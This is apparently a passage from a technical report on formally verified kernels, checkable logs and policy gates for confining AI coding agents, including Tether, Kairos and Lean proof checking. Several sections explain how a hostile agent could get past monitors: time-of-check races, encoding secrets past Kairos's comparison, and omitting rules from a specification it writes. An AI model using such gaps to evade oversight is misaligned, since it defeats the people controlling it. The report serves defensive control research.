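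The paper's completeness property is narrower than the title suggests, because it covers only actions that the agent had permission and budget to take. Refused attempts are not logged, although an investigator may want to see them first. For example, a log like this would contain none of the forbidden calls that seL4 refused in Alhindi's experiment. The paper argues that every attempt uses some of the agent's budget, which discourages probing. But the pipeline it describes checks permissions before deducting from the budget, so an attempt outside the agent's permissions appears to use none of it. The paper acknowledges that logging refusals would be a simple extension.

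A more serious limit is that the kernel does not carry out actions. An agent runs a command itself and then reports hashes of the input and output, and the kernel checks only that the report has the right form. An agent could run a command and report something else, or report nothing. By the membership test, the agent is therefore trusted to record every action, even though the paper places it outside the trusted base. The kernel does provide a weaker guarantee that an accepted report cannot later change without detection, as long as the paper's assumptions hold.

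### Recording before or after the action

PunkGo can also log a request for an action and then hold the action until a person approves it. For commands, the hold works only if something else, such as a sandbox, stops the agent from running the command before approval. A record made in advance can block an action only if the component that carries out the action requires that record.

The firm's gate could write "about to merge change 41" to the log, wait for an inclusion proof and enough cosignatures, and only then merge. It would then record the result in a second entry. If the gate crashed between the two entries, the log would contain an announcement with no result, and an auditor would know to investigate. If the gate logged only completed merges, a crash just after a merge would leave no record of that merge.

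Web certificates are moving in the same direction. The signed timestamp that browsers require today is only a promise to add the certificate to the log within a fixed period, so that nobody has to wait. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a bad certificate could be in use for up to twice that period before anyone can find it in the log. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, would close this gap by making the inclusion proof and the cosignatures part of the certificate, so a certificate could not exist until its entry was in the log.

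Waiting for a log entry slows every action, so it is best kept for rare, serious actions. Abdollahi and colleagues log each new encrypted web connection before it opens and other operations as they happen. The firm could likewise require an advance record for merges and uploads but not for reading files. If the log server or too many witnesses went offline, merges would stop until they came back, so no unrecorded merge would get through.

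## What formal verification has achieved and what it costs

Isolation and checkable logs reduce the number of parts a firm must trust, but there is always some code that has to work. The seL4 kernel is the best case for studying what it takes to prove such code correct, because its developers have published the code, the proofs, the cost and a long record of flaws.

### From specification to machine code

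The seL4 proofs start from an abstract specification, which describes how the kernel responds to every request a program can make, including invalid ones. A program refines a specification if everything the program can do is something the specification allows. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, describe proofs that connect four versions of the kernel: the abstract specification, a more detailed executable specification, the C code, and the binary code that runs on the processor. If Beh(X) is the set of behaviours possible in version X, the proofs establish that

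Beh(binary) ⊆ Beh(C code) ⊆ Beh(executable) ⊆ Beh(abstract).

A simplified example is the choice of which program runs next. The abstract specification might let the kernel pick any program that is ready. The executable specification picks the first one in a queue, the C code finds it by following pointers through memory, and the binary does the same with processor registers. The more detailed versions leave fewer choices open, but they never do anything the abstract specification rules out.

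To prove that the C code refines the executable specification, engineers first define which states of the two versions correspond. They then show, for each kernel operation, that if both versions start in corresponding states, every state the C code can end in corresponds to one the specification allows. Since this holds for every operation, it holds for every sequence of operations. The proof also needs invariants, which are facts that stay true between operations, such as that the kernel never holds a pointer to an object that no longer exists.

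Engineers call the result functional correctness. It rules out whole classes of ordinary bugs, such as buffer overflows and crashes, because the binary can do only what the abstract specification allows, and the specification allows neither.

People used Isabelle/HOL to write the proofs that extend down to the C code. Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof and can fill in some routine steps. Engineers compile the kernel with GCC, an ordinary compiler with hundreds of thousands of lines of its own, and automatic tools then prove that the binary matches the C code. A compiler bug that changed the kernel's behaviour would normally make this proof fail, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The original paper, Klein (2009), still had to assume that the compiler was correct.

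### Integrity and confidentiality

Functional correctness is only as useful as the specification. If the specification let every program read all of memory, a kernel that allowed this would be functionally correct. The seL4 team therefore also proved security theorems about the abstract specification.

According to the integrity theorem, a program can change a piece of data only if the system's access policy permits it. This resembles Rushby's condition that nothing visible to black changes when the kernel acts for red, except that an access policy can allow some changes.

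The confidentiality theorem limits what a component can learn. Take two states of the machine, *s* and *t*, that look the same to component *d*, although other components may hold different secrets in them. Write this as *s* ≈ *t*. Then

*s* ≈ *t* implies step(*s*) ≈ step(*t*),

unless the policy lets information flow to *d* from the component that is acting. If the two states never start to look different, *d* can neither read the secrets nor infer them. A third theorem, for availability, prevents programs from taking away each other's resources without permission.

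Klein and colleagues found these theorems much easier to prove about the abstract specification than about the code. Refinement then extends them to the binary. This is straightforward for integrity, because if the specification allows no unauthorised change, the binary cannot make one.

Confidentiality needs more care, because a kernel can meet its specification and still leak a secret. Suppose the specification lets the kernel run any ready program next. The kernel could run program A when a secret bit is 1 and program B when it is 0, and anyone who watched the order would learn the bit. The specification has to settle such choices before its confidentiality can carry over to the kernel.

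The theorems also depend on how engineers configure the system. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* states that integrity holds only if isolated components have no write access to each other. Confidentiality holds between the kernel's scheduling domains, which are groups of programs that take turns on the processor, but not between programs within a domain. If the firm put its coding agent and its credential broker in the same domain, the confidentiality theorem would not protect the broker's keys from the agent.

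### Which versions of the kernel have proofs

Each proof applies to one configuration, meaning one type of processor with one set of kernel features. Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in 2026. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* describes this as the last security proof for that processor type. *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) explains that the work was hard partly because the 64-bit Arm version supports virtual machines and floating-point arithmetic. Both leave data in processor registers that can remain there when the kernel switches to another program, and Proofcraft needed new proof techniques to show that the data does not leak.

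The table combines information from the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, the 2026 announcements, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, which lists the processors that have a proof for the compiled binary.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm with virtual machines | yes | no | no | no |
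| 64-bit Arm with virtual machines | yes | yes | yes, since 2026 | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V with processor-time budgets | yes, since 2026 | no | no | no |
| 64-bit Intel and AMD | yes | no | no | no |

All these proofs assume that the kernel runs on a single processor core. The Intel and AMD proof also leaves out virtual machines, which a coding agent would need to run Linux on seL4. A firm that wanted both a Linux virtual machine and the security theorems would have to use one core of a 64-bit Arm processor and trust the compiler. The processor-time budgets that limit each agent in Alhindi's team have a correctness proof only on RISC-V, and that configuration has no security proofs yet.

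### Size and effort

On 29 July 2009, the seL4 team removed the last "sorry", Isabelle's keyword for a missing proof, from the kernel's correctness proof. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was about 200,000 lines long, or roughly 27 lines for each line verified.

The whole project took about 25 person-years, including the kernel's design, documentation and implementation, and a lot of research on new tools. Heiser puts the correctness proof at 11 person-years, excluding the work on reusable tools. The team thought it could repeat the whole project in fewer than 10.

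Whether this is expensive depends on the comparison. Klein and colleagues estimate that verification costs about five times as much as good ordinary engineering. But an industry rule of thumb puts high-level security certification at $1,000 per line of code, or $8.7 million for seL4, and such certification involves no proof that the code is correct.

Verification of the C code also uncovered 144 bugs, in addition to the 16 that testing and student projects had found before it began in earnest.

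Heiser reports that the effort of verification grows with the square of the size of the specification, so a specification ten times as large needs about a hundred times the work. If engineers could divide the larger system into ten independent modules, the work would fall to about ten times the original. Heiser calls this estimate highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would add up to more than the single one. seL4 was hard to divide because the functions in such a small kernel depend heavily on each other.

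If the same rule held for small programs, one with a specification a tenth the size of seL4's would take a hundredth of the effort, or about six weeks instead of 11 years. Most components in the LionsOS design that Heiser describes have fewer than 500 lines, and early trials suggest that automated tools can verify them. At the 2026 seL4 summit, an engineer from the company Galois described verifying an existing Ethernet driver, written in C, on a tight schedule and budget.

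A proof also has to change whenever the code does. The seL4 proofs have grown from 200,000 lines to well over a million as engineers added features and support for more processors. This work is one reason many useful configurations of the kernel still have no proof.

### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* gives a list of what could still go wrong in a verified kernel:

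- Assembly code. About 340 lines on Arm handle entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to hardware. People have reviewed them, but the proofs take them as correct.
- Start-up code. About 1,200 lines load the kernel and put it into its first valid state, and the proofs begin only after that.
- Hardware. The processor must work as its formal description predicts, without tampering, overheating or stray radiation.
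- Caches and address translation. These speed up memory access and map programs' addresses to physical memory. The kernel must manage them correctly, so that they never affect its behaviour.
- Devices that access memory directly. A faulty network card could overwrite the kernel. Engineers must leave such devices out or verify their drivers. Processors have a hardware unit that can restrict devices, but no verified configuration covers it.
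- Timing. The proofs describe what the kernel does but not how long it takes, so a program might still learn a secret by measuring delays. Researchers are working on this.

The proof also depends on human judgement in one place. The kernel uses virtual memory itself, and the team had to work out by hand which conditions make that safe. Isabelle checked that the kernel meets those conditions, but it could not check that none were missing.

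Ordinary testing also rests on assumptions, though testers seldom write them down. Klein and colleagues point out that tests are informative only if the chosen inputs resemble real ones. Their example is a fault in address translation, which a test suite could miss even if it exercised every decision in the code, because the fault comes from wrong data rather than an untested path.

### Where the remaining bugs are

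The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. The Foundation promotes seL4, but the code and proofs are public, so a defect would be hard to hide. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of code the proofs don't cover, including the start-up code and the code that manages hardware.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) describes a critical bug. On 32-bit Arm processors, a program with certain permissions could crash the whole system by asking the kernel to perform a cache operation on a page of memory that was no longer in use. Every earlier version had the bug, including the configuration with the most complete set of proofs. The proofs didn't rule it out because they assume that cache operations are harmless. Systems built with seL4's standard tools for fixed designs don't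 give their components the permissions needed to cause the crash.

The same release fixed a worse bug in an unverified configuration for Intel processors. A virtual machine and its supporting program could together run their own code with the kernel's full privileges. A firm that ran its agent in this configuration would have been relying on isolation that had not been proved for that processor.

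For the next release, 17.0.0, the developers audited code that the proofs do not cover and fixed more problems. The Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting some of them.

Deliberate attacks give some further evidence that the proofs' assumptions were realistic. In a US military research programme, Boeing put seL4 on the mission computer of an unmanned helicopter, with ordinary software in a Linux virtual machine. A team of professional attackers started with full control of that virtual machine, much as if an agent had taken over its sandbox, but could not affect the rest of the system. The same team had broken into the programme's unmodified vehicles. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the system is secure.

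CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves like the source code, shows a similar pattern. The 2011 paper "Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports tests of many compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs and looks for cases where the compiled program does the wrong thing. Csmith had earlier found such errors in unproved parts of CompCert. After the developers fixed them, about six years of processor time revealed no more, and the version of CompCert then in development was the only compiler in the study in which Csmith found none.

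*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca and others, 2017) examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers and found 16 bugs. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the interfaces between verified and unverified code, such as the code that reads messages from the network.

So bugs in a verified system tend to be in what the proof assumes. A firm with a verified component would therefore gain little from retesting the proved code, and much more from testing and reviewing the code that feeds it data, the settings it reads and the specification. The seL4 developers run hundreds of tests for every code change, some of them to check that the specification describes what they intended.

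### How AI changes the cost

Much of the cost of verification is the time experts spend writing proofs. Language models can now write many of them. Researchers usually measure this by giving a model the statement of a theorem from the seL4 project and asking for a proof that Isabelle accepts.

Early results from using language models to write proofs were poor. In an earlier study cited in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 proved only 20% of the theorems in one benchmark, although nearly 40% of them had one-line proofs. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a best average of 27% for the same study. That paper's own model, published in February 2026, proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems. It has 7 billion parameters, small enough for a firm to run on its own computers.

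He and colleagues reported a higher rate in July 2026. Their system builds a proof one step at a time:

1. A small language model reads what remains to be proved and suggests up to 128 possible next steps.
2. Isabelle tries each step. Simple rules repair some of the rejected ones, for example by replacing the name of a lemma that doesn't exist with a similar name that does.
3. Other tools look for counterexamples and discard any step that leads to something false.
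4. The system continues from the most promising steps. If the search fails, it calls Sledgehammer, an automatic prover that comes with Isabelle.

This proved 77.6% of about 2,800 theorems, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. On theorems from parts of the project entirely absent from the training data, it proved 69.8%. More than half of the successful proofs took less than ten minutes.

The success rate overstates how much work the system saves, because many of the theorems have short proofs. When the human proof was longer than ten lines, the rate fell to around 20%. The theorems the system proved account for 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. He et al. also estimate that using the system would save experts 79.8% of their proof-writing effort, but this figure weights a one-line proof the same as a fifty-line one.

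However, both systems use models much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. In November, one of those leading models helped produce a proof 85 times as long as the original seL4 proof, which shows that long proofs are now feasible.

Writing proofs is also only part of the job. In these tests, experts have already written the specification, found the invariants and stated the theorem the model is given. A team that starts from nothing has to do all of that first. AI is beginning to help with these steps too. At the 2026 seL4 summit, John Hatcliff of Kansas State University described agents that draft the formal contracts for a system's components, as well as the code and the proofs, while people review the properties at set points.

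### Why nobody has to trust the author of a proof

A correct checker rejects an invalid proof written by a model, whether the flaw is a mistake or was meant to deceive people. A proof can take years to find, but checking it is mechanical because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic.

The checker can be much smaller than the tools that search for proofs. In Isabelle, only a small core of code can create a theorem, so a bug in the surrounding tools can make a good proof fail but cannot turn a false statement into a theorem. By the membership test, the model and the search tools are therefore outside the trusted base for the property that every accepted theorem is true. A hostile model can at most waste time, as it could against a policy gate with a precise enough rule.

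The Riemann hypothesis is the most striking example. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 as a statement about the points where a function connected with the prime numbers equals zero. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Instead of a full mathematical paper, he posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

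The next day, the Lean community announced that it had "full confidence" in the proof, though nobody could have read all that in a day. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the statement.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had written eight days before the release that people should ask four questions about any Lean proof generated by AI. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) describes how the community answered them:

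1. Is it the right theorem? Lean checks only the reasoning, so it will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Here the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where specialists had repeatedly reviewed it.
2. Does all the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did, and the proof files they exported were identical.
3. Did the author quietly change a definition or add an axiom? The community wrote the hypothesis again in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the same statement.
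4. Is Lean's own checker correct? Several checkers written independently of it examined the whole proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes one set of checks. The exported proof filled 61.6 gigabytes. Nanoda, a checker written in Rust, accepted it in under 28 minutes, and another checker, con-leche, took a little over three. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model helped find the proof. This would be a weakness if people had to trust the results, but Sutherland published the files, their cryptographic fingerprints and the commands, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the checks.

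### The checker, the axioms and the statement

A checker can have bugs. Lean's official one once had a flaw that could have let it accept a false proof, which its developers fixed within four hours of finding it. With several checkers, no single one has to be trusted on its own, but they are not fully independent, because they all implement the same logic, and nanoda and con-leche both read the same exported file. Two older checkers did not support a feature used in the Riemann proof, so they failed closed and gave no verdict.

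A firm that receives proofs from an untrusted model also has to protect the checker from the model. Compiling a Lean project can run code that the project's author wrote. The firm should therefore compile the project in a sandbox, then export the proof and check it somewhere else. Comparator, a tool that Lean introduced in June 2026, works this way.

Axioms are statements that a proof uses without proving. A single false axiom can make every statement provable, so people need to see the full list. Lean can print this list, which for the Riemann proof contains only the three standard axioms that most mathematics in Lean uses. The seL4 proofs assume that the axioms of higher-order logic do not contradict each other. The seL4 Foundation thinks that neither the axioms nor the prover is likely to be at fault, and advises anyone who is worried to look first at the assumptions about hardware and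 start-up code.

The statement of the theorem is a greater concern for software than for mathematics. Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in two lines, though these depend on many earlier definitions. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement before the proof existed, so whoever wrote the proof had no influence over the statement. Software specifications are usually longer and get less scrutiny. He et al. put the simplest abstract specification of seL4 at about 3,000 lines.

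The firm has no equivalent of Mathlib for its policy gate, so someone would have to write the specification. Suppose an untrusted model wrote it, along with the code and the proof, and omitted the rule that an engineer must approve changes to the deployment settings. Every checker would accept the proof, and the gate would let unapproved changes through. The model would be back in the trusted base unless people read the specification and noticed the omission.

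## Verifying the policy gate and its view of the agent's actions

The policy gate is the part of a control protocol best suited to proof today, because it is deterministic, it can be small, and its job can be specified precisely. But besides correct code, the gate needs accurate information about what an action will do and rules that express what the firm meant. A harmful action can get through if any of these fails, and the evidence for each is very different.

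### Rules that follow the data

Tether, the Google DeepMind design with a policy checker written in Lean, shows how much a proof about a gate can cover. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, a company's agent may read a sensitive inventory file and upload status reports to GitHub, but it must not send the inventory there. The agent proposes to upload a report, copy the inventory over it, and upload it again. The two upload commands are identical, but the gate should allow the first and refuse the second, because the file would then contain the inventory.

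Tether can do this because it labels every file and updates the labels as the agent works. The labels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a join (written ⊔), the lowest label at least as high as both. In the example, each file has a label on two scales, one running from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and the other from Trusted to Untrusted. If a program combines a sensitive, trusted file with a public, untrusted one, the result is sensitive and untrusted.

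The gate keeps track of three things: σ, which gives the label of each file and network address; T, the label of everything the agent has read so far; and the agent's privilege level. Tether describes whatever the agent does in terms of eleven abstract actions. Six concern files (read, write, create, delete, copy, concatenate), four concern the network (send, receive, upload, download), and one is gaining privileges. Each action changes the gate's state in a fixed way. For example:

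- Reading a file *r* changes T to T ⊔ σ(*r*).
- Writing to *r* changes σ(*r*) to σ(*r*) ⊔ T, because the agent may be writing down something it read.
- Copying *s* to *d* changes σ(*d*) to σ(*s*), joined with the label of the folder that holds *d*. T stays the same, because the agent has not seen the contents.

A simplified rule for the example allows an upload only if the file's label is no higher than Public:

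| Command | Abstract action | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | upload(report, GitHub) | Public | allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | copy(inventory, report) | Public | allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | upload(report, GitHub) | Sensitive | refuse | Sensitive |

The rule still works if the agent passes the inventory through several temporary files, because each copy keeps the label. The full rule also checks T, so an agent that has read the inventory cannot retype it and upload the result.

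Gates without labels have trouble with this example. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, evaluates each request on its own, so a rule that allows the first upload also allows the last. Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, can refer to past events, but Sistla and colleagues point out that it needs a separate pattern for each route the data might take. With *m* kinds of copying action and chains of up to *k* copies, the number of patterns is *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ. Three kinds of action and chains of up to four copies require 120 patterns, none of which match a chain of five. A broader rule could block uploads of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would block harmless reports too.

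### What the Lean proofs establish

Some of Tether's proofs apply to every policy in its language. If one rule blocks an action, adding a more permissive rule cannot unblock it. The order of the rules makes no difference, and a blocked action leaves the labels and privileges unchanged. A policy can also require another policy, in which case it cannot permit anything the required policy blocks. A firm could use this to let each team write its own rules under a company-wide policy that no team can weaken.

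Other proofs concern one particular policy, the 24 rules that Sistla and colleagues used in their experiments. They proved seven properties of it. One is that data labelled Secret never enters what the agent has read, provided the agent starts without any. Another is that the gate refuses every attempt to gain privileges once the agent has read sensitive or untrusted data. The theorems have the form

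for every sequence of actions *a*, the state after *a* is not bad,

where "bad" describes whatever the property rules out and the gate skips any action it refuses. The sequence can be of any length, so no amount of testing could establish this. The proof works by induction: the starting state is not bad, and no action that the rules allow can turn an acceptable state into a bad one.

The theorems about secret data define where the data has gone by tracing it from action to action, without using the labels. The proof would therefore fail if the gate could mislabel a copy of a secret file. A theorem that only ruled out the release of files labelled Secret would still hold, even though the mislabelled copy could leave.

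A language model searches for these proofs, but nobody has to trust the model because Lean checks each proof. If a property is false, the model looks for a sequence of actions that violates it, and Lean confirms the violation.

### Testing production code against a model

In Tether, the Lean definition of the policy is also the program that makes the decisions, so the running gate always matches the definition used in the proofs. A large deployment may need a faster program, though.

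Cedar's developers instead keep a formal model in Lean alongside the production code in Rust, and compare the two by differential testing. A program generates many policies and requests, runs both versions on them, and reports any disagreement. The theorems are about the model, and the tests are the evidence that the production code behaves the same way. Sistla and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for a faster version of Tether.

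This is strong evidence against ordinary bugs. If a million random requests produce no disagreement, the true rate of disagreement on such requests is probably below three in a million. But an agent can search for an unusual request that the two versions treat differently, and the generator may never produce it. The production code therefore still lacks the guarantee that the seL4 proofs give for a compiled kernel. A policy evaluator is simple enough, though, that someone could probably prove its compiled code correct too.

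AWS already enforces Cedar policies for agents at a gateway in its Bedrock AgentCore service, before an agent's tool call runs.

### Checking a change in permissions

Agents that work for days keep needing permissions nobody foresaw. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes a procedure for granting them in OpenShell, the company's software for running agents in sandboxes. The procedure is off by default. When it is on and the gate refuses a network request, the agent can propose a narrow new rule, such as permission for one program to update files in one folder of one repository. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the rule and can give a reason, which the agent may use to draft a narrower one. The agent can also explain why it wants the permission, but the developer's approval applies only to the rule. This is sensible, because a hostile model can write a persuasive explanation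 for a rule that does something else.

A developer who reviews dozens of these rules a day will eventually misread one. NVIDIA has therefore built a policy prover, which Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, presents as a successor to earlier work on permission policies at AWS. The operator first sets a boundary, the most that the agent may ever have. Z3, an automatic solver, then looks for a request *r* such that

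the proposed policy allows *r*, and the boundary forbids *r*.

If no such request exists, the proposal is safe with respect to the boundary. Otherwise, the solver produces one. Suppose our software firm lets its agent read bug reports in the billing repository and nothing else on GitHub. If the agent proposes a rule that allows reading anything under the firm's account, the solver might return a request to read the payroll repository, which a reviewer can understand at a glance. NVIDIA offers these examples as evidence for both human and AI reviewers.

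If every new rule only adds permissions and each stays within the boundary, all of them together do too, because any request they permit must be permitted by at least one of them. The firm could therefore accept a hundred such rules automatically without exceeding the boundary. But this guarantee covers only single requests. Each of the three steps in the inventory example might be within the boundary, and together they would still leak the file.

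The solver and the code that translates policies into logic must be trusted here, because a mistake in either could hide a dangerous request. The choice of policy language also matters, because some languages are so expressive that no algorithm can always decide whether one policy permits more than another. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives decidable policy comparison as one reason NVIDIA is adopting Cedar. Sistla and colleagues describe Cedar's solver-based analysis as verified in Lean, which would reduce the need to trust the translation.

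### When the request changes after the check

All these proofs take the gate's description of an action as given. If the agent asks to run a script called `report.py`, the name gives the gate almost no information about what the script will read or send.

An old solution is to watch the script's system calls, which are its requests to the kernel. A filter pauses the script at each call, checks the request and then lets the script continue. But the request may change between the check and the moment the kernel acts on it, which engineers call the time-of-check problem. For example, a program that opens a file keeps the file's name in its own memory. After the filter has read and approved the name, another part of the program may change it before the kernel reads it. The kernel then opens a file that the filter never approved, even if the rules and the code that applies them are correct.

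The remedy is to check a copy that the agent cannot alter, and then act on that same copy. This is easy for merges, because the gate can record the cryptographic hash of the exact change that the monitor and the engineer examined, and merge only a change with that hash. It is harder for commands, because a single command can cause thousands of system calls.

### How Tether infers what a command did

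Tether runs the command first and decides afterwards:

1. It runs the command on a temporary layer over the real files, so any changes go into the layer. A proxy holds outgoing network requests.
2. It records the system calls of the command and of every other program the command starts.
3. It works out which files each program has read, and turns the record into abstract actions.
4. If the policy allows all the actions, Tether applies the changes to the real files. If not, it discards them. The proxy releases or drops each network request according to the actions recorded up to that point.

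The third step involves guesswork, since system calls show that a program read one file and wrote another but not whether the contents are related. Tether assumes they are. This catches an agent that encrypts a secret before writing it out, because the label depends on what the program read, not on what the output looks like. The assumption also causes false alarms when, for example, an agent searches every file on the machine. The search reads the secret files too, so Tether treats the agent as having seen them.

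Sistla and colleagues supplied proofs for the policy engine but tested this inference by fuzzing. Each test starts from a plan for moving data between files, which determines the right labels and the right decision. The fuzzing program then carries out each step by a randomly chosen method, since Linux offers many ways to copy a file. They also had an AI agent try to get past Tether on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as they fixed the gaps it exposed. With so few tasks, the final 0% is weak evidence that Tether is secure, but the initial 40% shows that the first version had gaps. The fuzzing and the attacks both found bugs in the inference.

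Running the command first also removes much of the time-of-check problem, because the changes that Tether applies are the ones already in its temporary layer. Some of the problem remains because the labels depend on the recorded system calls, and a recorder that reads a file name from the program's memory can get a different name from the one the kernel used.

A gate also has to run where it can see the details its rules mention. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) considers an agent that tests a client's websites and may fetch pages but not submit anything. Web traffic is usually encrypted, so a check in the kernel can see where a request is going but not whether it fetches or submits. The check has to happen before encryption, or in a proxy that can decrypt the traffic. Tether's proxy so far decrypts traffic only for the simulated websites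 in its experiments, so a firm would have to add decryption for real websites before using the proxy on them.

David and colleagues also proved in Lean that no agent can violate its contract if every effect reaches the monitor and the monitor receives a correct description of it. They state these conditions as assumptions, so a firm would have to establish them separately for its own system.

### Holding effects at the boundary

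Kairos, the monitor for unmodified agents described by Hempel and colleagues, avoids inferring what happens inside the sandbox. The agent runs in a virtual machine, and the monitor sees only what crosses the boundary, through files, network requests or the agent's terminal. A tool call and a script that do the same thing look the same there. Hempel and colleagues give three guarantees that hold however the agent behaves:

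- Every effect on the outside world passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible until the monitor releases it.
- If the monitor refuses an effect, nobody outside ever observes it.

The last two are possible because the monitor can delay its decision. It keeps changes to files in a separate layer, much as Tether does. If the agent sends a request that would change something on a server, the monitor can hold the request and give the agent a placeholder answer so it can keep working. A request that fetches information needs an immediate decision because the agent can't continue without the real answer.

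Waiting lets the monitor use evidence that doesn't exist when the agent first acts. Suppose the agent follows an online guide and installs a script that runs whenever somebody saves work to the repository. Many such scripts are harmless. Kairos can hold the installation while the agent continues, and if the script then tries to send out a private key, the monitor discards the installation. Each check adds about one or two milliseconds, but holding effects reduces usefulness on long tasks. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks under attack, tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usefulness, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

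Kairos also deals with the time-of-check problem for shared files, because a program on the host carries out the file operations and the agent cannot change a request inside that program after making it.

The guarantees rest on an informal argument, not a machine-checked proof. They assume that the host and the monitor work correctly and that no other channel leads out. They also don't ensure that the monitor releases the right effects. To judge whether an effect is right, Kairos compares the values in an outgoing request with values the agent received earlier, ignoring only spaces and capital letters. An agent can get past this comparison by encoding a secret, so against a fully hostile agent Hempel and colleagues claim only confinement. A control protocol has to assume a fully hostile agent, so it is better served by Tether's cruder rule, which treats everything a program writes as derived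 from everything it read.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. This result measures the quality of Kairos's decisions, not the strength of the boundary, because the benchmark simulates its tools and an adapter replaced the virtual machine.

### What "in scope" leaves out of Tether's results

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding agents, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some runs the agent did only its assigned task, and in others it also pursued a harmful one. They replayed the same runs through Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model approves commands, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

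| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Ordinary runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmful runs blocked, LinuxArena | Ordinary runs blocked, LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs. If these were a random sample of attacks, the true miss rate would probably be below 1%. However, Sistla and colleagues counted only runs in which they could capture every action and Tether could model its meaning. They left out runs that they could not replay, for example because a service was missing. Among the other runs that they could replay, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena require somebody to judge the content the agent wrote, because a harmful act may not break any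 formal rule. A further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases, which Tether cannot yet follow in detail.

Tether can block all background processes and database connections, which would stop the attacks that use them. But many ordinary tasks need a database, and Sistla and colleagues give no false-positive rate for these stricter rules. The 100% result therefore shows that the gate works on the kind of attack it was built for, but it is little evidence of how common that kind is among all possible attacks. The comparison with auto mode also favours Tether, because Tether's abilities determined which runs counted.

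The false positive rate may also be optimistic, because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on benchmark traces until it no longer blocked too much ordinary work. Of the 74 ordinary runs it still blocked, 50 involved edits to protected system files that the task had not asked for, and a firm might want some of those edits blocked. But even a 4.7% false positive rate would mean about 47 false alarms for each real attack if one run in a thousand were harmful.

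The proofs cover only part of what has to work for these results to carry over to a real system:

| Trusted part of Tether | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| Policy engine and its 24 rules | Lean proofs about every sequence of abstract actions |
| Inference of abstract actions | fuzzing, attacks by an AI agent |
| System-call tracing, temporary file layer, network proxy | tests of the whole system |
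| Host's Linux kernel | an assumption; kernel flaws are outside the threat model |
| Lean's compiler and runtime | general use |
| Starting labels and lists of permitted hosts | human or AI judgement for each task |

Nearly all of the trusted base's code is in the unproved rows, mostly in the kernel. The last row is not in Tether's declared trusted base, but it passes the membership test. If somebody labels the inventory Public, even a correct gate will let the agent upload it.

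### From an instruction to a rule

Suppose the firm's managers tell the security engineer that the agent must never send customer data outside the company. The engineer has to decide whether an invoice number or a total across all customers counts as customer data, and whether a server rented from a cloud provider is outside the company, though the managers may not have thought about these questions.

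Even careful instructions leave such gaps. David and colleagues start from a typical brief for a security test, which permits testing all subdomains of one website with at most 10,000 requests. One subdomain might be hosted by another company that never agreed to a test. A page inside the permitted site might redirect the agent to a different site, and the brief doesn't specify whether the agent may follow. Their contract allows the original request, because its target is permitted, and blocks the redirected request if its target is not. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the brief didn't require it.

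*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the natural standard for a good translation. The instruction *N* and the formal policy *P* should agree on every decision:

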